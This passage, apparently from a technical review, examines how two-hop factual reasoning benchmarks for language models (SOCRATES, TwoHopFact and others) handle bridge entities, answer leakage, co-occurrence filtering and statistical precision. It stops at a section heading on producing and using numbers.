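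The full set is far from balanced. *Bridge Routing Heads* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2026) describes a multilingual extension that was built the same way and also has 82,020 items, so its breakdown very probably applies to the original too. The extension has 17 categories of bridge and 29 relations. People are the bridge in 23,804 items and countries in 18,893, together just over half the set, while only 17 items have an online service as the bridge. Even if the country items were spread over 300 countries, including historical ones, each country would be the bridge about 63 times on average.

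The extension puts each question in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Kim and colleagues used Wikidata's own labels and a template for each relation in each language, instead of translating English questions. They kept the head's name in English throughout, so that a model would not fail merely because it did not recognize a name in another script. Each item comes with five prompts, for example:

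| Prompt | English version |
|---|---|
| Two-hop question | What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper? |
| First one-hop question | What is the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper? |
| Second one-hop question | What is the capital of Canada? |
| Head removed | What is the capital of the country of citizenship of? |
| First relation removed | What is the capital of Stephen Harper? |

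An item qualified only if the model answered both one-hop questions correctly in the language under test and got both damaged questions wrong in all five languages. For Llama 3.1 70B in English, 10,059 items qualified, and the model answered 3,538 of their two-hop questions correctly. This 35% accuracy is an average over a very uneven mixture of bridges.

These checks show whether a model can reach the answer with part of the question missing, but not whether the head's name gives away the bridge. The name does so in several of Kim and colleagues' example questions. One asks for the spouse of Mark Thatcher's mother, another for the founder of the developer of Windows Update, and a third for the publisher of the work in which James Sirius Potter appears (*Harry Potter*). A fourth, which asks for the spouse of Elsa Einstein's spouse, also breaks the rule about single values, because Elsa and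 Albert Einstein had each been married before. Kim and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate something else, so the examples do not show how common such questions are.

### Using language models to find bridges that names give away

SOCRATES includes a direct test for this problem. Two of its first-hop relations lead to a country, one from a university to its location and the other from a person to their country of birth. For every such fact, Yang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to guess the country from the name of the university or person alone.

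For universities, the researchers asked two models whether the name contained a place and, if so, which country the place is in. They also asked whether any word came from a language other than English, and which countries use that language. For people, they asked about first and last names separately. For the baseball player Shohei Ohtani, the models had to list the countries where someone called Shohei was likely to be born, then do the same for Ohtani. If either model named the right country, the researchers dropped the fact.

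Asking for several candidates makes the test stricter, because a country counts as guessable even if it is not the most obvious guess. Using two models also makes it stricter. If each model missed 30% of the guessable names, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same name only 9% of the time. In practice, their misses probably overlap more than that, since models learn from similar text.

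The test may still have let through some names that look guessable. One example in the paper asks for the national anthem of the country where the Rishi Bankim Chandra Colleges are based, and many readers could guess from the name that the country is India. The test can also remove fair questions, because a model told to guess only from the name may still use what it knows about a famous university. Such errors would leave the dataset with fewer famous head entities.

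Natalie Portman and the International Graduate School of English, which is in South Korea, both passed the test. Names like the school's are especially useful because they suggest the wrong country. A model that relied on the name would probably give the British or American anthem instead of South Korea's. Yang and colleagues use this as part of their argument for taking the high scores on country questions seriously.

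They did not apply the test to other kinds of bridge. This omission matters little for years, since a person's name rarely reveals a birth year. It could matter more for cities, because a name that suggests a country also narrows the likely birthplaces.

The three sets differ most in which bridges they contain. Grouping their published counts by kind of bridge, with Kim and colleagues' breakdown standing in for the 82,020 queries, gives these shares:

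| Bridge | TwoHopFact | 82,020 queries | SOCRATES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 49.5% | 29.0% | 0% |
| Company or other organization | 27.6% | 29.0% | 0% |
| University | 10.8% | 0% | 0.8% |
| City | 9.3% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Country | 1.2% | 23.0% | 2.3% |
| Year | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Creative work, fictional character or other | 1.6% | 17.4% | 0% |

The first two sets have no questions with a year as the bridge entity, so they could not have shown how rarely models compose facts through years. SOCRATES has 6,975 such questions but only 166 with a country as the bridge entity, mainly because its co-occurrence filter removed most of the other country questions. Its pooled score therefore depends almost entirely on the year questions.

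## Choosing the answer entity and ruling out shortcuts

A model can sometimes reach the answer to a two-hop question without recalling the bridge entity. In the paper that introduced SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Johansson was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. But she is American, and the United States has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country, so a model could answer correctly without recalling her birth year.

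### How answers leak

A question set may have few possible answers, or one answer may be much more common than the others. Four of the 23 Summer Games from 1900 to 2000 were in the United States. If a set of questions like the one about Johansson included the same number of people for each of those Games, a model that always answered "the United States" would score 17%.

According to Yang and colleagues' counts, 18,483 of the 45,595 questions in TwoHopFact (41%) have a country as the answer. These questions belong to 13 relation composition types, such as the birth country of a novel's author. There are only about 200 countries, and a few of them probably account for most of the well-known authors, singers and companies, so a model can guess well. Another 7,380 questions (16%) ask for the bridge's mother, father or spouse. These answers should rarely repeat, so a default answer would almost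 never be correct, but a model is also less likely to know the fact.

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* limits guessing by using templates with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. It applies the same limit to the intermediate values. As a check that guessing doesn't work well, it cites the very low two-hop score of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, older model that should be decent at guessing.

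Even with guessing under control, the choice of answers can change scores a lot. The author made a version with only questions about which US state was the Xth to join the union or which element has a given atomic number, leaving out award winners and their birthdays. Claude Opus 4 rose from 31% on the full set to 52% on this version, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, which narrowed the gap between them from 29 points to one. The author tentatively attributes this to Gemini being much better at recalling facts about award winners.

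An answer can also repeat a name from the question, as in the TwoHopFact question about the birth country of Somalia's president, where the answer is Somalia. In another TwoHopFact question, about who founded the organization led by CEO Vasily Levanov, the answer is Vasily Levanov. There are 164 questions of that type, and many chief executives founded the company they run, so a model that copied the name might do well on them. The LessWrong post avoids such loops by never using the same kind of template twice in one question, which rules out questions like which element has the atomic number of oxygen.

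Finally, the head and the answer may have a connection that the question doesn't ask about, like Johansson's nationality. The question about the capital of the country where Frida Kahlo was born, in the style of Compositional Celebrities, has the same problem. The answer is Mexico City, and almost any biography of Kahlo mentions it because she was born and died there. Such leaks are hard to spot from a list of relations, because a pair like "birth country" and "capital" fails only for particular people.

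### The subject-object and relation-object shortcuts

A model uses the subject-object shortcut when it gives an answer because the head entity and the answer often appear together in its training text. It would tend to give the same answer to other questions about that head entity. A model uses the relation-object shortcut when it gives the usual completion of the question's wording, which it would tend to give for any other head entity too.

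An evaluator can therefore test for the subject-object shortcut by keeping the head entity and changing what the question asks, and for the relation-object shortcut by keeping the wording and changing the head entity. The table applies both changes to the Johansson question, assuming that a model names the United States by default as the host of the Summer Olympics. Ronaldinho, the Brazilian footballer, was born in 1980, the year of the Moscow Games.

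| Question | Correct answer | Subject-object shortcut gives | Relation-object shortcut gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer Olympics, year of Johansson's birth | United States | United States | United States |
| Winter Olympics, year of Johansson's birth | Yugoslavia | United States | Probably not Yugoslavia |
| Summer Olympics, year of Ronaldinho's birth | Soviet Union | Brazil | United States |

The three routes all give the same answer to the original question, but each gives a different answer to the Ronaldinho question. A model could still answer "the United States" by composing the facts but incorrectly using 1984 as Ronaldinho's birth year, which is another reason to ask the one-hop questions as well.

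Both shortcuts come from research on single facts. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) studied 32 fill-in-the-blank models, including Google's BERT, to find out, for example, whether a model completes "Barack Obama was born in" with whatever place appears most often near his name. They also wrote prompts with the same type of answer but a different relation, such as "X acquired Y" in place of "X worked for Y". A model that ignores the relation will give the same answer to both.

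A simple count of how often models choose the most frequent companion would not show that the frequency causes the choice. Elazar and colleagues therefore used a standard adjustment:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

X is whether a candidate answer is the subject's most frequent companion in the training text, and Y is whether the model predicts that candidate. Z is a confounder, something that could affect both. The notation do(X) means setting X, as in an experiment, rather than observing it. The formula compares candidates with the same value of Z, then averages over the values of Z. For the subject-object shortcut, Z was the number of sentences in which the subject and the candidate appear together, sorted into five bands. Apple's web browser Safari appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256, so both companies fall in the same band and differ only in rank.

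For the base version of BERT, appearing most often with the subject raised a candidate's chance of being the prediction by 18.5 percentage points. Appearing most often with the wording of the relation (the relation-object shortcut) raised it by 12.4 points. The presence of the exact sentence in the training data raised it by only 3 points. For the large version, the figures were 19.8, 9.3 and 4.1 points.

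Elazar and colleagues go too far in reading the first figure as the share of predictions that rest on co-occurrence. Their comparison includes ordinary factual prompts such as "Safari is a product of". A model that has learned who makes Safari will also give the name that appears with it most often, so some of the 18.5 points may reflect knowledge. Elazar and colleagues also point out that relying on an association can be sensible when a model lacks a fact, as in predicting that Enrico Fermi was born in Rome. In a two-hop test, though, an answer that is correct by luck in this way can't be distinguished from composition.

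### Testing for shortcuts by cutting out part of the question

Swapping heads and relations requires a new question each time. The deletion check in *Hopping Too Late* takes less work because it only removes part of an existing question, and each of its two deletions tests for one shortcut. A model that still answers Yoko Ono after "The spouse of the performer is" is using the relation-object shortcut, because the prompt doesn't mention "Imagine". If it answers Yoko Ono after "The spouse of Imagine is", the likely cause is a direct link between the song and her name.

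For Llama 3 70B, this check removed 11,686 of the 82,020 questions, or 14%. If a model answered all of these guessable questions correctly and composed the facts for 20% of the rest, its accuracy without the filter would be 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.20 = 31%, about one and a half times its true rate of 20%.

The check can wrongly discard a question or wrongly keep one. Songs don't have spouses, so a model may read "The spouse of Imagine" as the spouse of the song's performer, recall John Lennon, and make both hops. The check would then discard a question that the model had answered by composition. The researchers also looked only at the model's most probable completion. If Yoko Ono came a close second on the shortened prompt, they kept the question, although the same association could help the model with the full question.

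Deletion also tests one model at a time, so each model ends up with its own set of questions. Searching training text for the head and the answer gives one set for all models, and it works for proprietary models if other text can substitute for their training data.

### How SOCRATES was built

Yang and colleagues combined a careful choice of relations with a search of this kind:

1. They chose relations that lead to well-known facts but that writers seldom have reason to combine, such as a person's birth year and the winner of a Nobel Prize in that year.
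2. They excluded cases likely to leak, including relations with several values, overlapping names, and countries that a model could guess from the head's name. This left about 100,000 cases.
3. They searched 4.8 billion documents of the kind that developers use for training, and dropped each case whose head and answer appeared in the same document. About 32,000 cases passed.
4. They down-sampled these to the final 7,232 questions.

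The co-occurrence filter checks only whether the head and the answer appear together. The bridge has to appear with each of them somewhere, or the model would have no chance to learn the two facts. For example, if a question asks who won a Nobel Prize in the year a person was born, some pages should give the person's birth year and others should say who won the prize that year, but no page should mention both the person and the laureate.

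The filter is strict in that it counts two names as co-occurring even if they are at opposite ends of a very long document. It removed about two thirds of the cases, even though Yang and colleagues had already picked relations that seemed unlikely to put the head and the answer in the same text, so people evidently can't reliably judge by eye which facts are written about together.

Yang and colleagues also used Google Search to check whether the head and answer appear together, because the web contains pages missing from the 4.8 billion documents. But search results reflect the web on the day of the search, and they don't cover books or text that a developer has licensed privately.

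None of this rules out the relation-object shortcut, which doesn't depend on the head entity. To measure latent composability, the evaluator deals with this shortcut at the scoring stage by removing guessable questions.

### How much the filter changes the results

When Press and colleagues built Compositional Celebrities, they reasoned that people rarely connect a celebrity with, say, the capital of the celebrity's birth country. Yang and colleagues tested this by searching Dolma, a large open collection of training text, for the head and answer of each question. The two appeared together for 7,415 of the 8,693 questions, or 85.3%. Their paper gives the remainder as 1,728, but subtraction gives 1,278.

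This means the set can't be used to claim that a correct answer required composition, though it doesn't mean that models answered 85% of the questions with a shortcut. Keeping only the remaining 1,278 questions would leave an average of 75 for each of the 17 categories. At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error on 75 questions is about ±11 percentage points.

To see how much shortcuts inflate scores, Yang and colleagues compared SOCRATES with a matched set that had not been filtered. Measured composability was about three times as high on the unfiltered set, but they also scored that set more loosely, so the filter explains only part of the difference. For example, if looser scoring alone raised a score from 10% to 15%, and removing the filter then raised it to 30%, removing the filter would have only doubled the score. Many earlier evaluations used both unfiltered questions and loose scoring,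 and the comparison suggests that such scores can be far too high.

### Shortcuts in knowledge editing

In an ordinary test, the shortcut and the two hops lead to the same answer. Knowledge editing can make them lead to different answers, because editing one fact does not change an answer that is stored separately. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of changing the host country of the next Olympic Games from Japan to France. A model that relies on a direct link between the Games and Asia will still name Asia as the host continent.

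They used 3,000 questions from MQuAKE, a third of them with two hops and the rest with three or four. In more than two thirds of the cases, the head and the final answer appeared together in English Wikipedia at least once. Counts from a 10-billion-token sample of Dolma followed a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.74. These are some of their examples:

| Head | Answer | What the question asks | Co-occurrences in Wikipedia |
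|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | United States of America | Citizenship of Twitter's CEO | 35,435 |
| Fanta | Atlanta | Headquarters of Fanta's manufacturer | 25,834 |
| Jerry Rivers | Donald Trump | Head of state of Rivers's country | 0 |
| Nick Rimando | London | Capital of the country where the sport of Rimando's position began | 0 |

The count for Fanta seems too high for a soft drink. A plain text search may also have counted words that begin with "Fanta", such as "fantasy" and "fantastic". The pairs with no co-occurrences have a different problem, which is that a model can still guess the answer through the relation-object shortcut. A model asked for a head of state may well answer "Donald Trump" even if it has no information about Jerry Rivers, and a model asked where a popular sport began may well answer "England".

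Ju and colleagues then edited facts in GPT-J and Llama 2 7B with three editing methods and asked each multi-hop question in three wordings. They counted a shortcut failure when the model answered every one-hop question correctly after the edits but still gave the old answer to the multi-hop question. Between 15% and 24% of cases had at least one such failure, depending on the model and method, and the average was 20%. They describe this as about 20% of the failures, but in their results it is a share of all edited cases.

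The old answer could also survive because the edit changes the model's reply to the one-hop question but not what the model recalls when the same fact is only an intermediate step. The model could then still be composing, but with the old bridge. Ju and colleagues have some evidence for their own explanation, since cases that failed in all three wordings had higher average co-occurrence counts.

They also tried to remove the shortcuts directly. For pairs that co-occurred more than ten times, they set to zero the internal units that contributed most to the multi-hop answer. In Llama 2, shortcut failures fell from around 30% of these cases to between 21% and 25%. In GPT-J, they fell by less than four points. But success rates barely moved in either model, changing by between -1.2 and +2.7 points, so removing the old answer mostly did not make the models compose the new one. With one method,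 Llama 2 had almost ten points fewer shortcut failures but also slightly fewer correct answers.

Another comparison by Ju and colleagues provides even weaker evidence. They measured how far the units behind a multi-hop answer overlap with the units behind the one-hop answers, expecting a shortcut to produce less overlap. When GPT-J answered without written steps, the overlap was 3.4% for pairs that co-occurred ten times or fewer and 2.9% for the rest. The difference is in the expected direction, but both figures are so low that they are hard to interpret.

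*LMEnt* (2025) provides a cleaner result, but for single facts, using models whose training data the researchers could search. They put a false fact in the prompt, such as Rome being the capital of France, and checked whether the model then answered with it. Models gave the false answer most often when the subject and the original answer were weakly associated in the training data. As Ju and colleagues suspected, a strong direct association between two names seems to make a model keep giving its original answer.

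### Objections to filtering by co-occurrence

Finding the head and the answer in the same document does not prove that the model used a link between them. Pairs that appear together tend to involve well-known entities, and a model may compose facts about those entities better for other reasons. Suppose a model knows both facts for 1,000 questions, with these invented results:

| | Head and answer appear together | They never appear together |
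|---|---|---|
| Well-known entities | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Obscure entities | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All questions | 220 of 500 (44%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |

Co-occurrence adds only ten percentage points within each row, although the totals make the model look nearly three times as accurate with it. Since half of the questions are about well-known entities, the adjustment that Elazar and colleagues used gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35% with co-occurrence and 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25% without it. The real comparison between SOCRATES and its unfiltered counterpart could contain some of the same distortion. The adjustment only works for confounders that someone has measured, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge about their own estimates.

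Names can also share a document by chance. If two names appear independently in a and b of N documents, they will share about ab/N documents, and the probability that they share none is roughly e^(−ab/N). If "United States" appears in 5% of 4.8 billion documents, a person named in 10,000 of them will share about 500 with it by chance. The same person would share an expected 0.1 documents with a Nobel laureate named in 50,000, and that pair would pass the filter about 90% of the time.

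The filter therefore removes nearly every question whose answer is a very common name, including questions that a model could only have answered by composing the facts. It keeps questions with rarer answers and tends to keep those with less popular head entities. The 166 country-bridge questions left in SOCRATES are therefore probably not typical of country-bridge questions in general. A high score is good evidence that a model can compose facts, because the filter has removed the easiest alternative explanation. A low score is harder to interpret, since the filter may have left mostly difficult questions.

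Conversely, a pair absent from the searched documents may still have been in the model's training data. Developers of proprietary models don't publish that data, and it may be much larger than 4.8 billion documents. By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event never occurs in a sample of size N, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/N. If a model's training data were similar to the searched text but three times the size, a pair with no co-occurrences in the search could still appear together in up to about nine training documents. Ju and colleagues treated a shortcut as evident only above ten co-occurrences, so nine might have little effect. But they chose that threshold for a much smaller collection and an older model, and nobody knows how few repetitions a current model needs to learn a shortcut.

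Real training data may also contain more languages than the searched text, and a search for English names would miss a Japanese page about the same two people. Even within one language, a search will miss pages that use an alias not on its list.

Publishing a two-hop dataset can create the co-occurrence that its builders tried to avoid, because a file of questions and answers puts each head next to its answer. A model later trained on that file could learn the pair directly. For this reason, the public code for the LessWrong post no longer includes the files for a related set of questions, but it does include a script that regenerates them. Balesni and colleagues don't need to search for co-occurrences because they train models on invented facts, whose heads and answers can't have appeared together in earlier text.

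## Countries, years and other numbers as bridges

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested 41 models on SOCRATES. Five were proprietary, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest were open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters. Each question was an unfinished sentence, and the researchers told models trained to follow instructions to fill in the blank without explaining the answer. The two best models composed facts more than twelve times as often through countries as through years:

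| Latent composability | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Country bridges | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Year bridges | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| All questions | 7.6% | 8.4% |

Two of the paper's examples, with answers from the open model Qwen 2 72B, illustrate the gap. The model correctly gave "Nokor Reach" as the national anthem of the country that is home to the Royal University of Law and Economics (Cambodia). But when it had to name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Nyenrode Business University was founded, it answered Albert Camus. The correct answer is Hermann Hesse. The model could recall both the university's founding year, 1946, and Hesse's win that year.

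Writing out the reasoning removes most of the difficulty. GPT-4o's score on all questions rises from 7.6% to 92.8% with a chain of thought, and chain-of-thought scores differ much less between countries and years. The year questions therefore can't be hopelessly ambiguous or badly worded, and models mostly fail them when they can't write down the year. Telling a model to think step by step "only internally" does not have the same effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.1% with that instruction, even though the prompt also told it to work out the birth year and use it.

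### How the mixture of questions sets the overall score

Of the 7,232 questions in SOCRATES, 6,975 (96.4%) have a year as the bridge and 166 (2.3%) have a country. The other 91 go through cities and universities. Leaving those 91 aside, and writing c for the share of country questions:

overall score ≈ c × country score + (1 − c) × year score

For GPT-4o this gives 0.023 × 84.5% + 0.977 × 5.7% = 7.5%, very close to the reported 7.6%. The overall score is almost the year score, and a different mixture would have produced a very different headline. The figures below are arithmetic from the two scores by type, not measurements:

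| Share of country questions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.1% | 7.1% |
| 2.3% (as in SOCRATES) | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 45.1% | 44.7% |
| 75% | 64.8% | 63.6% |

The 0.5% row roughly matches the mixture the researchers would have had without down-sampling. About 32,000 cases passed their co-occurrence filter, but the researchers then removed most of the year questions because these far outnumbered the others. The 75% row is close to the mixture in Compositional Celebrities, where 6,552 of the 8,693 questions have a country as the bridge.

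The ranking of the two models also depends on the share of questions that have a country as the bridge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher when that share is below about a third, and GPT-4o scores higher when it is above. These differences would determine the models' order on a leaderboard, but they are small enough to be noise.

Yang and colleagues conclude that scale improves latent composability only marginally. On questions that count for both models, GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, or 118 questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4 points, or 31 questions. Nearly all the questions have a year as the bridge, so the conclusion about scale applies mostly to year bridges.

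### How precise the country figure is

A score based on at most 166 questions could be badly off. The paper doesn't say how many country questions count towards each model's score, but its totals allow an estimate. GPT-4o composed 438 questions correctly, which was 7.6% of those that counted, so about 5,760 counted. If C of these were country questions and the rest were year questions, then:

0.845 × C + 0.057 × (5,760 − C) = 438

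This gives C ≈ 139 country questions, of which GPT-4o got about 117 right. The 95% confidence interval for its country score is about 78% to 90%. The same calculation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 434 successes at 8.4%, gives about 116 country questions and an interval of 75% to 88%. The intervals overlap too much to tell which model is better at country questions.

The estimate ignores the city and university questions, but including them would change it little. If all 91 counted for GPT-4o and it got half of them right, C would fall to 88 and the interval would widen slightly, to between 76% and 91%.

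A more serious problem is that the questions aren't independent. In 101 of the 166, the model has to name the anthem of a university's country, and several universities can be in the same country. A model that can't get from Cambodia to its anthem will probably fail for every Cambodian university. If there were three questions per country and the model always got all three right or all three wrong, 139 questions would count as only about 46 independent ones, and the interval would run from 71% to 92%.

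Even the bottom of that range is far above the year score, which is based on about 5,600 questions and has a margin of error of only ±0.6 points for GPT-4o. The gap between the two kinds of question is therefore real. The 84.5% figure is much less certain, and it describes the unusual country questions that passed the filter.

### The number of possible bridges

Years might be harder bridges because there are more of them, so the model has more candidates to tell apart. Yang and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe the relations through years as having "high arity" and cite a theoretical result about composition.

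There are about 200 countries, but a question about a prize or competition often has fewer possible bridge years. The first Nobel Prizes date from 1901, so at most about 125 years can serve as the bridge in a Nobel question. The number is smaller for the Masters golf tournament, which began in 1934, and the Eurovision Song Contest, which began in 1956. A question about the Winter Olympics has only about two dozen possible bridges.

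A few countries may dominate the country questions, which would leave fewer than 200 realistic candidates. But a short list of candidates mainly helps a model guess, and the evaluation discards a correct answer if the model also gives it with the head removed. Separate scores for each event would better test whether the number of bridges is the main cause. If it is, Winter Olympics questions should be much easier than Nobel questions.

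### A limit proved for one layer

The theoretical result comes from *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) and concerns a single transformer layer, the unit that language models stack many times. The layer has to compose two functions, g from a set A to a set B and f from B to a set C, where each set has n members. Given x in A, it must output f(g(x)). In a two-hop question, g would be the first relation, f the second, and B the set of bridges.

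Suppose the layer has H attention heads (parts that each gather information from the other tokens), an embedding dimension of d (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) and p bits of precision per number. The theorem states that the layer cannot solve the problem correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n log n

The proof treats the layer as a conversation between three people. Grace knows g, Faye knows f, and Xavier knows x and has to give the answer. Grace can tell Xavier g(x) in a few bits. But Faye has to send her message before anyone can tell her which value Xavier needs, so in effect she has to send the whole of f. There are n^n possible functions from n bridges to n answers, so specifying hers takes n log n bits. The left side of the inequality is the most that the layer can pass to Xavier. Each head sends him d numbers for a weighted average and one number for the total weight,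 at p bits each.

At realistic sizes, the theorem explains little about SOCRATES. With 200 countries, n log n is about 1,530 bits, and with 125 years it is about 870. A layer with 32 heads, an embedding dimension of 4,096 and 16-bit numbers can pass on 32 × 4,097 × 16 ≈ 2.1 million bits, so the theorem rules out composition for such a layer only when there are more than about 124,000 possible bridges. The theorem would also make countries harder than years, because there are more of them.

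The proof also doesn't carry over to a model with many layers, and Yang and colleagues say that it covers only one. With a second round of messages, Xavier could tell Faye which value he needs, and she could reply with a single answer. Another limit is that the theorem assumes the prompt spells out both functions, while a model answering from memory has them in its weights. The result helps show why the order of the steps matters in composition, but it can't account for the gap between 84.5% and 5.7%.

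### Country facts learned together

As a possible explanation, Yang and colleagues also speculate that models more often encounter facts about countries together, or already composed, during training. A page about a Cambodian politician might mention the Cambodian anthem, but few pages about a person mention who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year they were born.

The premise has some support. The co-occurrence filter removed most of the country questions, so heads and answers linked by a country evidently often appear in the same documents. But in the remaining questions, the head and the answer never appeared together in the searched text. The explanation therefore works only if practice on other Cambodian people and institutions helps with one that the model has never seen next to the anthem.

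Alternatively, the filter may have missed some shortcuts. To check, the researchers searched for the country questions on Google, which by their estimate covers about 400 billion documents, and dropped any question whose head and answer appeared together. Only five models still had at least 30 countable questions. Their scores fell by an average of 3% in relative terms, which would lower a score of 84.5% to about 82%. For one model scoring 80% on 30 questions, the margin of error is ±14 points, so the check can't rule out a moderate effect. But it makes it unlikely that most of the country score comes from leaked pairs.

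The open model OLMo 7B provides cleaner evidence, because researchers can search all its training data. Yang and colleagues found 110 questions for which OLMo could recall both facts at some point in training, never seemed to be guessing, and had no training sequence containing both the head and the answer. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and 12 of those only after it had learned both single facts. So a model can sometimes compose two facts even if the head and the answer never appeared together in its training data. The 12% success rate is generous, though, because it counts a correct answer from any of 557 saved versions of the model.

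It is much less clear whether practice carries over to new entities, and the results of one controlled experiment are discouraging. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* describes small models trained from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the training text also included two-hop facts that didn't name the intermediate friend or enemy. After fine-tuning on questions about part of this group, the models correctly answered 54% to 76% of the two-hop questions about the rest, depending on the format of the added text. For people who had appeared only in single-fact biographies, accuracy never rose above 2%.

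This fits the idea that models need to see facts in composition, but it doesn't test the explanation for countries. The people from the single-fact biographies were new both as heads and as bridges. A Cambodian university that has never appeared near the anthem is a new head with a very familiar bridge, Cambodia, and the experiment included no such case. The successes are open to doubt too, because the added text also covered the people in the test questions, so the models may have stored some of the composed facts directly. The paper suggests that the training produced associations specific to each entity. The co-occurrence filter in SOCRATES is meant to exclude that kind of success.

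An experiment with familiar bridges and new heads would be more conclusive. Until then, "learned together" is a reasonable guess about why countries do well as bridges. There is evidence for its premise, but little evidence that the premise explains the higher accuracy.

### Bridge type and second relation vary together

All these explanations assume that the bridge makes the difference. In SOCRATES it may not, because the country questions and the year questions also ask for different things:

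| Bridge | What the question asks for | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Country | National anthem | 123 |
| Country | Numeric country code | 36 |
| Country | Founding year of the country | 7 |
| Year | Winner of a Nobel Prize or the Masters | 5,118 |
| Year | Host city of an event, or European Capital of Culture | 1,451 |
| Year | Leader of the country hosting the G7 summit | 269 |
| Year | Host country of an event | 137 |

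No second relation appears with both country and year bridges, so the difference in scores could come from the relations rather than the bridges. Models may simply be better at recalling anthems than prize winners.

The one-hop check doesn't remove this difference. A fact passes if the model answers correctly, whether it gives the answer a probability of 99% or 40%. If models give the correct anthem a much higher probability than the correct laureate, the second hop will be harder for laureates even when both facts pass.

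The head entity is a university in 138 of the 166 country questions (83%), but in only 716 of the 6,975 year questions (10%). In almost all the other year questions, the head entity is a person.

The builders also screened the two kinds of question differently. For year questions, they dropped cases where the country of the person or university matched the country of the winner or the event. Otherwise, a model could name a Swedish laureate for a Swedish author and be right by luck. Because guessing a compatriot now gives a wrong answer, the remaining questions are harder than a random sample would be. For country questions, the builders removed heads whose names give the country away.

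These differences would have to be very large to produce a gap of nearly 80 points by themselves. But nobody has measured them, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to the bridge.

### A crossed design

To separate the effects, an evaluator could ask about the same people through both kinds of bridge, and require the same kind of answer each time. For example:

| | Answer is a person | Answer is a city |
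|---|---|---|
| Bridge is the birth country | First president of that country | Second-largest city in that country |
| Bridge is the birth year | Winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature that year | Host city of Eurovision that year |

The capital would fail the co-occurrence filter, although it would be a more natural choice than the second-largest city. Yang and colleagues found the head and the answer in the same document for all 468 Compositional Celebrities questions about capitals.

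The evaluator could then fit a model such as

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × (year bridge) + c × (city answer) + d × (year bridge and city answer) + h

where each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise, and h is an adjustment for each head. If b is strongly negative and d is close to zero, years are worse bridges whichever kind of answer the question requires. If d is large, the effect of the bridge depends on what the question asks for.

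Each cell would need several relations, because relations such as "second-largest city" don't apply to years and no relation can appear in both rows. With only one relation per cell, an unusually hard relation could be mistaken for an effect of the bridge. The evaluator should also match the cells on how much probability the model gives to the correct one-hop answers. The number of questions needed is manageable. By a standard approximation, detecting a difference of δ around a score of p with 80% power takes about 16p(1 − p)/δ² questions per cell, or 100 for a 20-point difference around a score of 50%.

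### Questions that pass through integers

Ryan Greenblatt's January 2026 dataset, the one on which filler after the question raised accuracy, uses integers smaller than years as bridges.

Most of its questions begin with a fact whose value is an integer, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death, or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. The integer X then leads to the element with atomic number X, the Xth state to join the union, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 + X. The awards are Miss America, the four acting Oscars and four of the Nobel Prizes. One such question would be "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the atomic number of zinc)?" The model has to recall that zinc's atomic number is 30, add 1900, and recall that Sinclair Lewis won in 1930.

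The bridge in a two-hop question is sometimes a state or a person rather than a number. For example, the second hop can go from a state to its motto, or from an award winner to a birthday. In ten examples that Greenblatt drew at random, the bridge is an integer in seven, a state in two and a person in one.

As the one-hop check on Claude Opus 4.5 showed, the single facts are rarely the problem, and always giving the commonest answer would score under 5%. These are the latent results for the two models with published figures both with and without filler:

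| | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions, using whichever of three settings worked best (filler, repeating the question five times, or neither). Repeating the question helped the other models about as much as filler did.

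Gemini's three-hop scores are close to what we would expect if each join failed independently. A three-hop question requires two joins instead of one. If each join succeeds 60% of the time, both succeed 0.6² = 36% of the time, and Gemini scored 34% with filler. Without filler, the prediction is 21% and the score was 18%. The pattern does not hold for four-hop questions, where three joins would give 22% but every model scored at or near chance. The questions at each length use different facts, so the three-hop match could be partly luck.

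Greenblatt acknowledges that the templates cover a limited range of facts and that the Gemini scores depend on his workaround for reasoning he couldn't turn off, which included putting 20 worked examples in the prompt. The unusual format could have lowered the scores, and hidden reasoning could have raised them. He doubts that hidden reasoning raised them much, partly because he limited replies to 20 tokens and partly because Gemini still failed the four-hop questions, which reasoning should have made easy.

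### Producing a number and using it

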